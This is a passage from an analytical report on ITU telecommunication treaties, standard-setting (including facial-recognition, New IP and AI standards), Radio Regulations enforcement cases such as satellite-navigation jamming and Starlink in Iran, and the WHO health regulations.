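The conference met in Dubai from 3 to 14 December 2012, with 151 states attending. The ITU's secretary-general, Hamadoun Touré, had declared that it was not about the Internet, but its rules obliged it to consider whatever members proposed. Pepper and Sharp compare the main proposals with the results:

| Subject | What some states proposed | Final text |
|---|---|---|
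| The Internet | Define it and recognise each state's right to regulate its "national segment" | No mention in the treaty; a non-binding resolution |
| Names and addresses | Extend the rules on telephone numbers to Internet names and addresses | Rules on telephone numbers only |
| Security | Cover cybersecurity and information security | States "shall endeavour" to keep networks secure and robust |
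| Spam | Require action against it | States "should endeavour" to limit unsolicited bulk messages |
| Traffic routes | Give states control over routes, or at least a right to know them | Operators choose routes by mutual agreement |
| Service quality | Require operators to negotiate it, and let them charge online services for it | No new duty, apart from a vague one on mobile roaming |

Delegates made large concessions on the spam clause to keep the support of reluctant states. Some African governments said spam was using up much of their expensive international bandwidth. Opponents feared that a rule against it would legitimise content filtering. Delegates kept a clause but dropped the word "spam", and added a general statement that the regulations do not deal with content. It is unclear how a government could apply both provisions. Neither the security clause nor the spam clause provides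 for any verification or penalty.

Companies had interests on both sides. Network operators would have gained from a right to charge online services, while an American trade association of computer and communications companies campaigned against a larger role for the ITU.

### The last two days

The first split came over the resolution on the Internet. The United States, Britain and others had kept the subject out of the treaty, so Russia proposed a non-binding text instead. It asked the secretary-general to keep the ITU active in developing broadband and the "multistakeholder" model of the Internet, in which companies, engineers and campaigners share decisions with governments. But it defined that model by citing a paragraph of an earlier United Nations summit text that gives a role in Internet policy questions to governments and intergovernmental organisations, and not to companies or civil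 society. Several countries asked, without success, for a balancing reference to another paragraph, which recognises that the existing arrangements had worked well.

At about 1.30 a.m. on Thursday 13 December, the chairman, Mohamed Al-Ghanim, asked for a "sense of the room". Delegates raised their nameplates, and he declared that a majority had adopted the internet governance resolution. *WCIT Split After Split “Vote” On Internet Governance Resolution* (Ermert, 2012) reports that New Zealand, Sweden and Spain recorded objections. The ITU normally decides by consensus, and Touré had said the conference would too. Terry Kramer, head of the US delegation, said his country had "not come to this conference in anticipation of a discussion on the internet".

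That night delegates turned to the preamble. They had broadly accepted a sentence committing states to apply the regulations in line with their human rights obligations. Some governments wanted to add a right of access to international telecommunication services for member states. This grew out of a proposal from Sudan and Cuba, both under US sanctions, for a right of access to websites. Opponents replied that human rights belong to individuals and that a telecommunications conference should not invent new ones. It was also unclear whose services a state would have a right to use.

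Al-Ghanim and Touré tried to persuade the supporters to drop the addition. After a long debate, Iran called for a vote, the only official one of the conference, and the addition passed by a majority. The chairman declared the regulations approved. The United States announced that it would not sign, and Britain, Sweden and others followed.

On 14 December, 89 of the 144 eligible delegations signed the treaty and 55 did not. Most of the signatories were emerging economies, led by Russia, China, Brazil and the Arab states. The United States, Japan, Canada, Australia and most of Europe did not sign, but neither did Kenya, Costa Rica and Colombia, so the division was not simply between rich and poor countries.

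Pepper and Sharp blame the access clause for the split more than any other disagreement. They say it came so late that delegations had no time to consult their capitals, and many that might have signed did not. This explanation is plausible for undecided governments but less so for the United States. Ermert reported before the final vote that the Americans and Europeans had made clear they would not sign a treaty with the slightest implication for the Internet.

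### Two versions of one treaty

The new version took effect on 1 January 2015, but only for states that had completed their own approval procedures. States that did not accept it remained bound by the 1988 version. Countries that had refused to sign, or had not attended, could still join later by notifying the secretary-general.

Under the Vienna Convention, two states follow the 2012 version of the treaty if both have accepted it. If only one has, the 1988 version governs their relations because it is the one they have in common. An operator in a country that accepted the 2012 version may therefore work under different rules with different neighbours.

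The split has caused little practical trouble, at least in Europe. Both versions of the regulations allow special arrangements, so operators on either side can sign whatever commercial contracts they like. ITU's *Final Report of the Expert Group on ITRs* (2026) describes a survey by some of the group's members, which found no operators in their region that used the regulations and none that the two versions had inconvenienced. Another regional survey found operators that did rely on the regulations, some by citing them in their contracts. Some members also argued that operators depend on the regulations without mentioning them, since the clause on special arrangements is what frees them from the old payment system.

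### Why the vote did not produce a stronger rule

The majority in Dubai used its votes to adopt a non-binding resolution and a sentence in the preamble. Negotiators had already weakened the operative clauses in the hope of universal agreement, and the majority did not restore the stronger wording. More than a third of the eligible states still did not sign the weakened treaty.

Gilligan's point that an outvoted state can refuse to sign applies fully to Dubai, though it applied poorly to Codex. States also lost little by refusing. The 1988 regulations stayed in force, so a government that rejected the new version kept its existing rights and contracts. The ITU could not authorise trade retaliation, and the signatories offered nothing that outsiders would miss.

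A stricter text among the 89 signatories might still have been worthwhile if they had hosted most of the activity they wanted to regulate. ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai* (2012) quotes Touré's remark that the signatories represented most of the world's people and the great majority of its unconnected people. But the United States, home to the largest Internet companies, did not sign. A rule on how online services should pay for network use, for instance, would have had little effect without the governments that could enforce it on those companies.

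### Overreach or minority veto?

Defenders of the refusal to sign see the Dubai conference as an attempt by governments to take over a field that other institutions already ran well. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers coordinates domain names, and engineers write the technical standards in open bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force. Companies and civil society take part in this work, while at the ITU only governments vote. The defenders were not reassured that the treaty didn't mention the Internet, because they believed some signatories meant to apply it to the Internet anyway. Their argument gained support when Russia declared, on signing, that it regarded the Internet as a new global telecommunication infrastructure and reserved the right to make public policy on how it is governed.

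The opposing view is that a minority with market power prevented rules that most states wanted. The Regional Commonwealth in the field of communications (RCC), a group of communications authorities that includes Russia and several other former Soviet states, made this case in a statement annexed to the expert group's report. The RCC argues that some countries now write their own regional technology treaties, closed to outsiders, while keeping their ITU obligations at the 1988 level. It says that developing countries without such treaties have only the ITU, where these same governments have stopped engaging. The RCC concludes that some parties' lack of interest should not stop the majority from improving the treaty.

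The first account explains the refusal in Dubai better. The majority adopted and signed its text, so the minority did not veto anything, but no ITU voting rule could oblige the minority to take part. The complaint about obstruction is stronger for the years since, when governments content with the old arrangement have been able to block any agreement to revise it.

### From Dubai to Doha

Since 2017, three successive expert groups have held sixteen meetings about the regulations. The plenipotentiary's Resolution 146, which governs the process, was titled *Periodic review and revision of the International Telecommunication Regulations* (2018) after the 2018 plenipotentiary in Dubai. The 2022 version, ITU's *Resolution 146*, resolves only to continue considering issues relating to the regulations, "including their review". The latest expert group then disagreed about whether its mandate allowed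 it to discuss revision or examine the text clause by clause.

Its members also disagreed about whether having two versions was a problem. Some wanted a single text for everyone, like the Radio Regulations, while others saw no practical difficulty. They were also divided on whether it made sense to regulate new technology through a treaty, which is slow to change. One participant, Hill, proposed adding duties on artificial intelligence. Governments would have to ensure that AI systems never have full autonomous control of critical systems in international networks, and would try to have training data and model designs disclosed. The proposal appears in an annex of individual statements and does not represent the group's view.

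The final report of March 2026 lists four possible courses and records no consensus on any of them:

- suspend discussion because members do not agree;
- suspend it until they do;
- convene yet another expert group;
- hold a new world conference to revise, streamline or abolish the regulations.

RCC's *Final Meeting of ITU Expert Group on International Telecommunication Regulations Concludes* (2026) presented three of these as recommendations, omitting the first. The RCC preferred a new conference, possibly alongside the ITU's standardisation assembly in 2028.

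The question went to the plenipotentiary in Doha, held from 9 to 27 November 2026. According to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*, African states had submitted an amendment to Resolution 146 two days before it opened. Some proposals were to reopen negotiations and others to end the review. The Internet Society warned that another conference could repeat the split of 2012 and lead to treaty rules on matters that other institutions handle better, and it opposed holding one.

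Attendance and signatures in Doha suggested much more unity than in Dubai. Of the 194 members, 179 took part and 158 signed the Final Acts, the conference's formal results. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) reported consensus on the ITU's priorities, which include standards for artificial intelligence. But the numbers are not directly comparable. The Internet Society had expected no changes to the founding treaties, so a signature in Doha probably committed a government to much less than one in Dubai.

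When the conference closed, the public did not know how it had settled the dispute over the regulations. The ITU did not explain in its announcement what happened to the rival proposals, and only authorised ITU users can open the provisional Final Acts, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. The ITU would probably have announced a new world conference if delegates had agreed to one, so further review or a suspension seems more likely.

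## Technical standards at the ITU, from facial recognition to AI agents

Most ITU rules never go before a treaty conference like the one in Dubai. They are non-binding Recommendations written by study groups, which are committees of engineers and officials that each cover one technical field. The ITU's standardisation sector approved 381 standards and related texts between July 2024 and May 2025, according to ITU (2025). Companies have far more influence over these standards than over the ITU's treaties. In May 2025 the sector had 266 sector members and 228 associates, many of them businesses.

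### How a draft becomes a Recommendation

To propose a standard, a state or sector member submits a written proposal, often with a first draft. If the study group accepts it, the group adds the standard to its work programme and members revise the text over several meetings. A standard typically takes around two years. According to Wouters's *Corporations and the Making of Public Standards in International Law*, some delegates have remarked that companies increasingly write the standards instead of governments.

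When the study group considers a text mature, it chooses between two approval procedures. The sector's rules of procedure, as adopted in Geneva (ITU, 2022), give both kinds of approval the same status.

| | Traditional procedure | Alternative procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Usual subjects | Texts with policy or regulatory implications, such as tariffs and numbering plans, and texts of doubtful scope | Everything else |
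| Who takes part in approval | States only | States and sector members |
| First stage | The ITU asks states, at least three months before a meeting, whether the group may consider approval; 70 per cent of replies must agree | Four weeks for comments; without substantive comments, the text passes |
| Second stage | No state delegation at the meeting may oppose the text | Experts revise the text and allow three more weeks for comments; remaining disputes go back to the study group |

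The 70 per cent rule is weaker than it sounds because it counts only the states that reply. If ten states reply, seven are enough, and if none replies, the text goes ahead anyway. Approval is harder to get at the meeting, where a single delegation can block the text. A delegation with milder doubts can have a note of its reservation attached to the standard. Under the alternative procedure, a government that dislikes a text has four weeks to notice it and object.

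The ITU introduced the alternative procedure in 2001. ITU's *Standards approval* estimates that it cut approval times by 80 to 90 per cent, to an average of two months, and that the "vast majority" of standards now take this route. The page gives no percentage, but other records are consistent with this. In July 2026 the study group on signalling and testing put forward 17 drafts under the alternative procedure and 2 under the traditional one, according to ITU's *Executive Summary of SG11 meeting (Geneva, 14-22 July 2026)* (2026). Across the whole sector, an ITU list shows about 90 approvals under the traditional procedure since the current four-year study period began in 2025. That is a little over one in ten of all texts, at the recent rate of about 400 a year. The traditional procedure's share of standards alone is probably somewhat higher, because the 400 texts include supplements and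 other documents.

States do use their power to refuse. ITU (2025) lists 20 items that the multimedia study group handled under the traditional procedure between 2022 and 2024. The group approved seven, rejected two and carried the rest over. The rejected drafts concerned remote driving and civilian drones that use machine vision. In July 2026 the signalling group also failed to approve a draft on a global registry of mobile phone identity numbers.

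### The facial-recognition drafts

The multimedia study group began work on a face-recognition standard in late 2017, but it drew little attention outside the ITU until the *Financial Times* reported on leaked drafts in December 2019. The companies proposing standards for facial recognition and for video, city and vehicle surveillance included the telecommunications equipment maker ZTE, the camera maker Dahua and the state-owned operator China Telecom.

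According to South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards*, the drafts would require systems to keep a database of the faces they detected, recording each person's race and skin colour as well as marks such as scars. Suggested uses ranged from checking employees' attendance to police examining people in public places. Police could also compare "the country's fugitive library with the local population library" to find criminals in hiding.

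Human rights lawyers objected that the drafts had crossed from technical specification into policy recommendation. A purely technical standard might set an image format so that one company's cameras work with another's software. A requirement to record race goes further, because it determines what the police can search for. Comparing fugitives with the local population also requires the authorities to have residents' faces on file. In many countries, people would expect parliament to debate these choices, but a government could adopt them by buying equipment that met the standard. Campaigners called the proposals a threat to civil liberties, according to Engadget's *Chinese companies want to help shape global facial recognition standards* (2019). Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* (2019) linked them to the surveillance of China's Uighur minority, for which the same industries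 had supplied technology.

The companies had expected to finish the drafts by the end of 2019 and win fast approval. But the study group moved the face-recognition draft to the traditional procedure in March 2020 and agreed to stop work on it in April 2021, according to the entry for ITU's *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems* (2017), and the ITU never adopted it. The entry includes no reason, but the change of procedure came only three months after the leak, so the publicity probably mattered. Under the traditional procedure, one determined government could have stopped the draft.

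Related standards advanced more easily. In March 2019, before the leak, the same study group completed texts on the use of big data in visual surveillance, on cloud platforms for surveillance systems and on the architecture of "intelligent" surveillance. A draft on recognising vehicles in surveillance video, which shared two editors with the face-recognition draft, stayed in the alternative procedure and reached the final comment stage in October 2025. ITU's *Requirements for vehicle recognition application in intelligent video surveillance systems* (2025) lists public security among its uses. Following a car across a city can reveal much the same things as following its driver's face, so it is debatable whether this text lacks policy implications, but having two procedures protects the public only if someone at the meeting raises that question.

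### New IP

In September 2019 Huawei, the operators China Mobile and China Unicom, and China's industry ministry asked the standardisation sector to study New IP, a replacement for the TCP/IP protocols that carry Internet traffic. Huawei argued that the existing protocols could not support future applications.

Dutch and British internet registries criticised the idea at a meeting in February 2020. They argued that Internet protocols had developed from the bottom up and that engineers were already doing the relevant research in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and its research arm. Britain and the EU governments saw no evidence that these bodies were failing. They also feared that a design controlled by governments and established operators would split the Internet into locally controlled networks. Wouters notes that the Western side was also defending its own position, because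 it has long dominated technical standard-setting.

Two study groups discussed New IP during 2020, but it never became a standard. Under the ITU's rules, a study group normally needs consensus among the states and companies present before it can propose a new subject of study. Opponents therefore had a chance to stop New IP long before there was a standard to approve.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

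An ITU Recommendation carries no penalty for non-compliance and works mainly through purchasing. A ministry that wants a camera network for its capital but has no engineers who can write a specification can require bidders to comply with an ITU standard. Companies whose products already comply can bid at once, while their competitors have to redesign theirs. When the city later extends the network, the new equipment has to work with the old, which gives the first supplier an advantage.

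This is why companies spend money on writing voluntary standards. Huawei has reportedly submitted about 2,000 proposals to ITU study groups, on subjects including 5G, cybersecurity and AI. ITU approval can also make a new technology look legitimate to governments that take no part in other standards bodies. Observers say that African states in particular tend to follow ITU standards because they lack the resources to develop their own. Governments in the Middle East and Asia have also adopted them as policy, including some that buy Chinese infrastructure under the Belt and Road Initiative, China's foreign investment programme.

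There is little evidence for this last step. Most accounts, including Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses*, draw on the same *Financial Times* reporting, and none gives a count of the laws or public tenders that cite an ITU text. Chinese companies were already selling AI surveillance technology in 63 countries by September 2019, before the ITU had any face-recognition standard. Dropping the draft denied them an endorsement but probably didn't reduce their sales much.

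Market pressure also pushes companies to follow standards for connecting networks, because a company whose equipment won't work with anyone else's loses customers. The pressure is weaker for costly safety standards, which a company may save money by ignoring unless buyers or regulators insist on compliance. The ITU has a programme to check products against some standards, with 16 registered testing laboratories in July 2026. These laboratories test whether equipment conforms to a Recommendation but don't check how governments use it.

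### Openness and consensus

The ITU did not immediately respond to the *South China Morning Post*'s request for comment on the leaked drafts. It generally answers such criticism by saying that its process is open to its members and works by consensus. ITU (2024) describes the system it shares with two other standards organisations as "voluntary" and "consensus-based". In its 2025 activity report, the ITU says that study groups give due consideration to human rights and that its staff work with the UN human rights office.

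The defence has some merit. Any state can object to a draft, and the face-recognition and New IP proposals both failed. Companies also take part under their own names, whereas at Codex most industry representatives sat inside national delegations. But the public has less access than members do. The ITU restricted the October 2019 version of the face-recognition draft to registered users, so campaigners depended on a leak. During the New IP dispute, the EU made a related complaint that the ITU is top-down and leaves out stakeholders who can take part in the IETF.

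Consensus also means less when few states are present. The July 2026 meeting on signalling and testing drew 196 delegates from 42 countries, just over a fifth of the ITU's membership. Most of the vice-chairs the ITU listed as missing study group meetings between July 2024 and April 2025 were from developing countries such as Rwanda, Zambia and Uzbekistan. The governments most likely to adopt ITU standards may therefore have the least influence over them.

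### Standards for AI

By March 2026 the ITU had issued or was developing more than 470 AI standards and related publications. The ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) describes the AI work of eight study groups in the standardisation sector.

| Field of the study group | AI work |
|---|---|
| Network operation | Tools for running and managing networks |
| Environment | Measuring the environmental impact of AI systems |
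| Signalling and testing | Network optimisation; methods for monitoring machine learning |
| Quality of service | Predicting call and connection quality |
| Future networks | Communication between AI agents; benchmarks for generative AI in telecommunications |
| Security | Threats to AI agents, trust frameworks and identity management |
| Smart cities | AI for city services |
| Multimedia | Image compression; robots and other AI systems with bodies |

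Most of this work is about making equipment compatible or making it perform well. For example, in April 2026 the multimedia group approved a standard for customising the appearance, voice, personality and habits of "digital humans", the animated characters that talk to users (CADE, *ITU publishes framework for customising digital humans*, 2026).

The security group's work comes closest to AI safety. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, such as buying goods or changing network settings. If agents have verifiable identities, websites can refuse unknown agents and investigators can trace a harmful action to the agent's operator. Identity standards would help much less when a properly identified agent does something its operator never intended.

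Two more drafts, on the security of AI systems and of generative AI, were awaiting approval under the traditional procedure in early December 2026. Any state at the deciding meeting could block them. If the ITU approves them, its rules discourage substantive changes, apart from additions and corrections of serious errors, for about two years, which is a long time for a technology that changes every few months.

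Some other projects may become relevant to safety. In July 2026 the signalling group started work on a framework for AI testing. The ITU also leads a collaboration on detecting deepfakes and labelling AI-generated media, whose members include Adobe and the coalition behind a leading labelling standard. The collaboration has so far produced one policy paper and one technical paper. None of the work in the March 2026 report deals with testing models for dangerous abilities, reporting serious incidents or limiting training. The report summarises a large programme and may omit smaller projects, but it would probably include any major effort on these subjects.

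The Doha conference in November 2026 kept the same priorities. Gibson reports that governments agreed by consensus to promote the "secure and interoperable use of AI technologies". They also agreed to support AI standards that make networks more efficient and resilient, and to help developing countries build skills. A separate priority is to promote children's safe use of telecommunications, taking new technologies into account. These decisions direct the ITU's own work for the next four years, and the published priorities include no safety duties for AI developers. This may partly explain why governments that could not agree on the future of the telecommunication regulations had little trouble agreeing on AI.

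### ISO and IEC

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) also write voluntary standards, including many on AI. Their members are national standards bodies, some of which are private associations and others state agencies. ISO and the IEC therefore do not consult governments separately, as the ITU does under its traditional procedure, although governments can influence their national bodies.

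The joint ISO and IEC committee on biometrics works on some of the technology covered by the abandoned ITU draft. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 37 Business Plan 2023* (2024) lists projects on testing biometric systems in video surveillance and on measuring how accuracy varies between demographic groups. Unlike the ITU draft, which treated race as information to store, the second project would help buyers find out whether a system makes more mistakes with some groups than with others, though neither project settles whether the police should use the technology.

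State interests still play a role in organizations whose members are national bodies. Chinese nationals led ISO from 2015 to 2018 and the ITU from 2015 to 2022, and another became president of IEC in 2020. European and North American companies are most active in industry-led bodies such as the IETF, so each side tends to prefer the forum where it is stronger. ISO, IEC and the ITU have cooperated formally since 2001. With the engineers' association IEEE, they now share a database of more than 800 AI standards and technical publications.

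## The Radio Regulations, a binding treaty revised every few years

Most ITU standards are voluntary, but the Radio Regulations bind every member state. Governments agreed on the first version in Berlin in 1906, and a World Radiocommunication Conference now revises them every three to four years. The next conference will meet in Shanghai from 18 October to 12 November 2027, according to AKOS (2026), Slovenia's communications regulator. The rules are detailed. For example, in one narrow band, satellites serving mobile users must keep their signals weaker over the part of the United States between 71° and 125° west than over the rest of the country.

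### From allocation to protection

The system works in five steps:

1. **Allocation.** The conference divides the radio spectrum into bands and allocates each to one or more services, such as broadcasting, aviation or satellite communication. Allocations can differ between three regions of the world.
2. **Licensing.** Nobody may operate a transmitter without a licence from the government of the country where it stands. The government chooses a frequency that fits the allocation table.
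3. **Coordination.** If a planned station or satellite could affect other countries, the government sends its technical details to the ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau, which publishes them. Other states can object, and the governments then negotiate changes to its power, direction or frequency.
4. **Registration.** The Bureau checks the frequency against the Regulations and enters it in the Master International Frequency Register.
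5. **Protection.** Other states must take registered frequencies into account when they license their own stations. A newcomer that causes harmful interference normally has to change its signal or stop.

A government may use a frequency in a way that breaks the allocation table only if it causes no harmful interference, and it cannot complain about interference it receives. Registration therefore gives governments a practical reason to complete the earlier steps.

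States can lose this protection. A satellite network normally loses its place in the register if it is not in use within seven years of the first filing. ITU's *Résumé des décisions de la 102ème réunion* (2026) records two cases from July 2026. The Bureau had asked China to prove that a satellite was still operating in its BLMIT-1 network, and the network came off the register after China did not answer the request or two reminders. Australia asked for two more years to launch a satellite after repeated manufacturing delays, but was refused because the operator had knowingly chosen a complex design on an unproven platform.

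### Why keeping the rules pays

Suppose two neighbouring countries each have a radio station near their border and agree to use different channels. Each station then reaches 100,000 listeners. If one moves to the other's channel, the signals interfere and each reaches only 40,000, so neither government gains by breaking the agreement, even without punishment. The stations would do equally well with the channels swapped, so the agreement matters because it lets both governments know which channel is whose.

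Now suppose the two stations must share a channel and agree to limit their power. If both comply, each reaches 80,000 listeners. If only one raises its power, it reaches 100,000 and drowns out much of the other's signal.

| Listeners reached by A and B | Both comply | Only A breaks the rule | Both break the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate channels | 100,000 and 100,000 | 40,000 and 40,000 | 100,000 and 100,000 (swapped) |
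| Limited power on one channel | 80,000 and 80,000 | 100,000 and 40,000 | 60,000 and 60,000 |

Under the power limit, country A does better by cheating whatever B does. It reaches 100,000 listeners instead of 80,000 if B complies, and 60,000 instead of 40,000 if B cheats too. The agreement will last only if A expects B to retaliate or someone else to impose a penalty. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued, in writing about arms and trade, that deep agreements need enforcement. Their argument applies to the power limit but hardly at all to the separate channels.

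Much of the Radio Regulations resembles the first case. A government that ignores the register risks interfering with its own broadcasts and satellite links as well as its neighbours'. Governments still argue over who gets the better frequencies, because early applicants have an advantage, but once they agree they have little reason to break the arrangement.

Italy's FM stations are closer to the second case. Many operate outside a frequency plan that European states agreed on in 1984, and they interfere with stations in neighbouring countries. Italian broadcasters would lose their audiences if these stations closed, while listeners abroad suffer much of the interference. France reported in 2026 that Italy had suspended talks with it because of a European Commission infringement case. The ITU responded that the case did not release Italy from its treaty obligations, and it blamed the difficulties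 on Italy's decision not to follow the plan.

### How states find and report breaches

Verification under the Radio Regulations starts with the affected state, which usually notices interference without any inspectors because its own services are disrupted. Its monitoring stations measure the signal and locate its source. The state then reports the source to the responsible government, which must acknowledge the report quickly and, if a safety service is at risk, investigate promptly. If that fails, the state can ask the Bureau for help and take the matter to the Radio Regulations Board.

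The ITU's plenipotentiary conference elects the Board's 12 members as individuals, and the Board has recently met three times a year. It can find that a state has broken the rules and urge that state to stop, but it cannot impose fines. Mario Maniewicz, the Bureau's director, told the Board in March 2025 that neither it nor the wider ITU community had any "enforcement capability" (ITU, 2025). A Bloomberg report reprinted by gCaptain says the ITU can suspend a rule-breaker's access to new frequency permits. That is hard to reconcile with Maniewicz's remark and with the Board's later conclusion in the Iranian case that it could not suspend existing permits.

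Complaints can work without penalties. Britain reported interference with the BBC World Service on the shortwave frequency 15,295 kHz. China ran its own monitoring campaign and found only the BBC's signal. Britain detected no interference in daily checks from 26 March 2026. The Radio Regulations Board thanked both governments for their cooperation.

### Satellite-navigation jamming

Aircraft and ships find their position from faint satellite signals. A transmitter on the ground can drown these out (jamming) or imitate them to give a false position (spoofing). The Radio Regulations prohibit both.

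Estonia complained to the ITU in November 2024 that measurements placed the source of interference with its satellite navigation in Russia (Administration of the Republic of Estonia, *Harmful interferences to GNSS system*, 2024). A later complaint, on file at the Estonian regulator TTJA, included readings from February 2025 at the main civilian GPS frequency and counts of affected aircraft over Lithuania. The evidence convinced the Board, which concluded in July 2025 that Russia was jamming the region deliberately to protect its own infrastructure. The Board added that a war between two countries did not excuse endangering others (ITU, *Harmful Interference to Radio Navigation Satellite Service*).

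Moscow has denied the accusations, although an account quoted by gCaptain says the Russian delegation "didn't deny" them at an ITU meeting. By March 2026 the interference had spread to mobile phone networks and was no longer limited to high altitudes. In July Lithuania was still reporting that Russia did not answer its complaints. The UN's aviation agency condemned the disruption in October 2025, and Russia lost its seat on the agency's governing body because of it, according to Reuters' *UN aviation assembly closes with rebuke of Russia over satellite navigation jamming* (2025). These political penalties were evidently not enough to stop the interference.

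Russia still uses the system when it is the victim of interference. In 2026 it complained that someone in Ukraine was deliberately jamming its Yamal 402 satellite, which carries television and commercial communications. The Board urged Ukraine to comply with the same rule that Russia was breaking in the Baltic.

The Board had more success with Israel. Jordan and Egypt complained about interference with navigation, and Israel at first said it could not find a matching source on its territory. After the Bureau brought the three governments together in July 2025, Israel promised to transmit only against an imminent threat to life or critical infrastructure, and for no more than 15 minutes at a time. By November the Board had heard of no further complaints. Israel probably found it easier to compromise because it could keep jamming in emergencies, whereas Russia wanted more continuous protection.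 The settlement depended more on talks between neighbours than on the Board's findings.

### Starlink in Iran

The dispute over Starlink, the American company SpaceX's satellite internet service, concerns the licensing rule. Iran never licensed the service, but people smuggled in terminals and used them through accounts registered abroad. Norway is responsible for the network at the ITU because it filed the satellite system, and the United States is listed on the filing as an associated government.

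Iran complained in early 2023 and submitted tests showing that a Starlink terminal worked on its territory. A 2019 conference resolution, revised at the 2023 conference, requires a filing government to limit terminals to licensed ones "to the extent practicable" and to help stop unlicensed transmissions. Norway and the United States said that customer contracts already prohibited such use and that Starlink could not practicably check the location of every terminal. The Board was not persuaded, because users in Iran had received a warning in English and Persian, which suggested that Starlink knew where they were. ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services* records that the company had also disabled more than 2,500 terminals operating illegally elsewhere.

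Norway then said it would not make the operator switch off terminals unless the rules explicitly required it. The Board had already conceded in July 2025 that the resolution did not state this duty, but considered it implied. Norway's reading of the wording is reasonable, but it leaves the rule with little effect against an operator that can locate terminals and chooses not to.

In March 2026 the Board found that Norway had not complied with the Regulations, and urged Norway and the United States to have the terminals disabled. The United States replied that the Board was exceeding its mandate. The Board also concluded that it had no authority to suspend a network's frequencies for this kind of breach. It repeated that conclusion in July, after Iran had asked for a suspension and neither Norway nor the United States had answered. In October Iran summoned Norway's ambassador to protest, according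 to *Iran summons Norwegian envoy over US weaponization of Starlink for subversion* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet PressTV.

A state can therefore lose registered frequencies if it does not use them, but not if an operator uses them to break another country's licensing rules.

Both sides have security interests at stake. Iran's ambassador told the ITU in January 2026 that "terrorist groups" had used Starlink to coordinate sabotage during protests, according to ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026). Enforcing the rule would also have cut off Iranians who used the service to avoid state control of the Internet. The Board tried to keep out of the wider conflict by declining to consider Iran's complaints about the content of a satellite channel and about American and Israeli damage to its telecommunications infrastructure.

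### Tightening the rules

The regular conferences make it possible to tighten rules without negotiating a new treaty each time. A major change in 2019 dealt with companies that claimed frequencies for constellations of hundreds or thousands of satellites and launched very few. Until then, a single satellite could be enough to secure the frequencies for an entire constellation. The conference set milestones for constellations in certain bands, counted from the end of the seven-year period:

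| Time after the seven-year period | Share of satellites required in orbit | If the operator falls short |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 10% | The constellation shrinks to 10 times the number in orbit |
| 5 years | 50% | It shrinks to twice the number in orbit |
| 7 years | 100% | It shrinks to the number in orbit |

An operator that registers 1,000 satellites and has 70 in orbit at the first milestone can therefore keep at most 700 registered. If it has 300 in orbit at the second, its limit falls to 600. The penalty applies automatically, without a finding of bad faith.

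The milestones are stricter on paper than in practice, because the Board can grant more time. De Selding's *ITU Board rejects Liechtenstein deadline-waiver request for 2 LEO constellations* reports that the Board once refused Liechtenstein and its partner Rivada a one-year extension for two constellations. But in 2023 the Board waived the first milestone for the 3ECOM-1 constellation, partly because Liechtenstein had a plan to meet the second. When the second deadline came on 10 June 2026, Liechtenstein asked for another year. The planned rocket had failed in January, and the operator signed a replacement launch contract two days after the deadline. The Board suspended the deadline and asked for evidence that the satellites would otherwise have been ready. In November Space Intel Report reported an extension for the company Open Cosmos, probably in the same case, with a 50 per cent cut in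 the size of its constellation.

Tighter rules have done less to stop jamming. The Bureau warned governments in 2022, and the 2023 conference adopted a resolution on preventing interference with satellite navigation, according to ICAO's *ITU Regulations and Actions to protect the RNSS from Harmful Interference*. Interference in the Baltic grew worse afterwards. Members also gave the Board a way to publicise cases, and in 2025 it published web pages on jamming and on Starlink in Iran, the second over objections from Norway and the United States. The Board will report the problems with unlicensed terminals to the 2027 conference, which could write the implied duty into the rules, but the governments that now reject the Board's reading will have a say in that text.

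The conferences also take up rules for new services, such as satellites that connect directly to ordinary phones. These satellites operate under an experimental ITU rule, and regulators from Spain, Britain and the United States want the 2027 conference to agree on a permanent one (de Looper, 2026, *Regulators look to WRC-27 for direct-to-device rules*).

### Operators on national delegations

Satellite and mobile operators sit on many national delegations to the conferences and take part in the technical studies beforehand. The satellite company SES, for example, wants the 2027 conference to protect its existing bands, open new ones and allow smaller antennas between 13.75 and 14 GHz. According to *U.S. Finalizes Spectrum Positions Early for WRC* (Neenan, 2026), the American delegation will push to extend US satellite-sharing rules internationally. Kane and Scherer (2026), in *A US Agenda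 for World Radiocommunication Conference 27*, urge the United States to open more spectrum to satellites and warn that China, the host, will push for rules that harm American interests.

Satellite operators, unlike tobacco companies, need the treaty. A satellite costing hundreds of millions of dollars is worth little if someone else can drown out its signal, so its owner wants strong protection, at least for itself. The main disputes are often between companies. Operators of high-orbit satellites, which stay above one point on the Equator, rely on power limits on the newer low-orbit constellations, and the two groups are fighting over whether to relax those limits in 2027. Each side can check the other's technical claims, which a government would struggle to do if the industry were united.

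The Starlink case shows both effects of relying on operators. Norway's claim that it was impractical to check every terminal came from its satellite operator. But other operators had explained in an ITU working group how their own systems disabled unauthorised terminals, and the Board cited this when it rejected Norway's explanation.

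## The WHO Pandemic Agreement and the revised health regulations

The International Health Regulations, which bind every state that does not opt out, are the WHO's nearest equivalent to the Radio Regulations. After COVID-19, governments amended the health regulations and negotiated a new treaty, the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which was adopted under the same constitutional power as the tobacco convention. The amendments took effect in September 2025, less than sixteen months after the World Health Assembly adopted them. The Assembly adopted the treaty in May 2025, but states still could not sign it in early December 2026.

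### Checking reports of an outbreak

The older Regulations covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, and the WHO depended on governments to report cases. In 2002 and 2003 China was slow to report SARS, a new respiratory disease that spread to more than two dozen countries. Governments rewrote the Regulations in 2005 so that the WHO could use other sources. The procedure works as follows:

1. A government that judges an event to be a possible international emergency must notify the WHO within 24 hours.
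2. The WHO may also use unofficial reports, such as news articles or messages from doctors. Before acting on one, it must consult the government concerned and ask it to verify the report.
3. The government must reply, or at least acknowledge the request, within 24 hours and supply the public health information it has.
4. The WHO offers to help assess the risk. If the government refuses, the WHO may tell other states what it knows when the danger justifies it.

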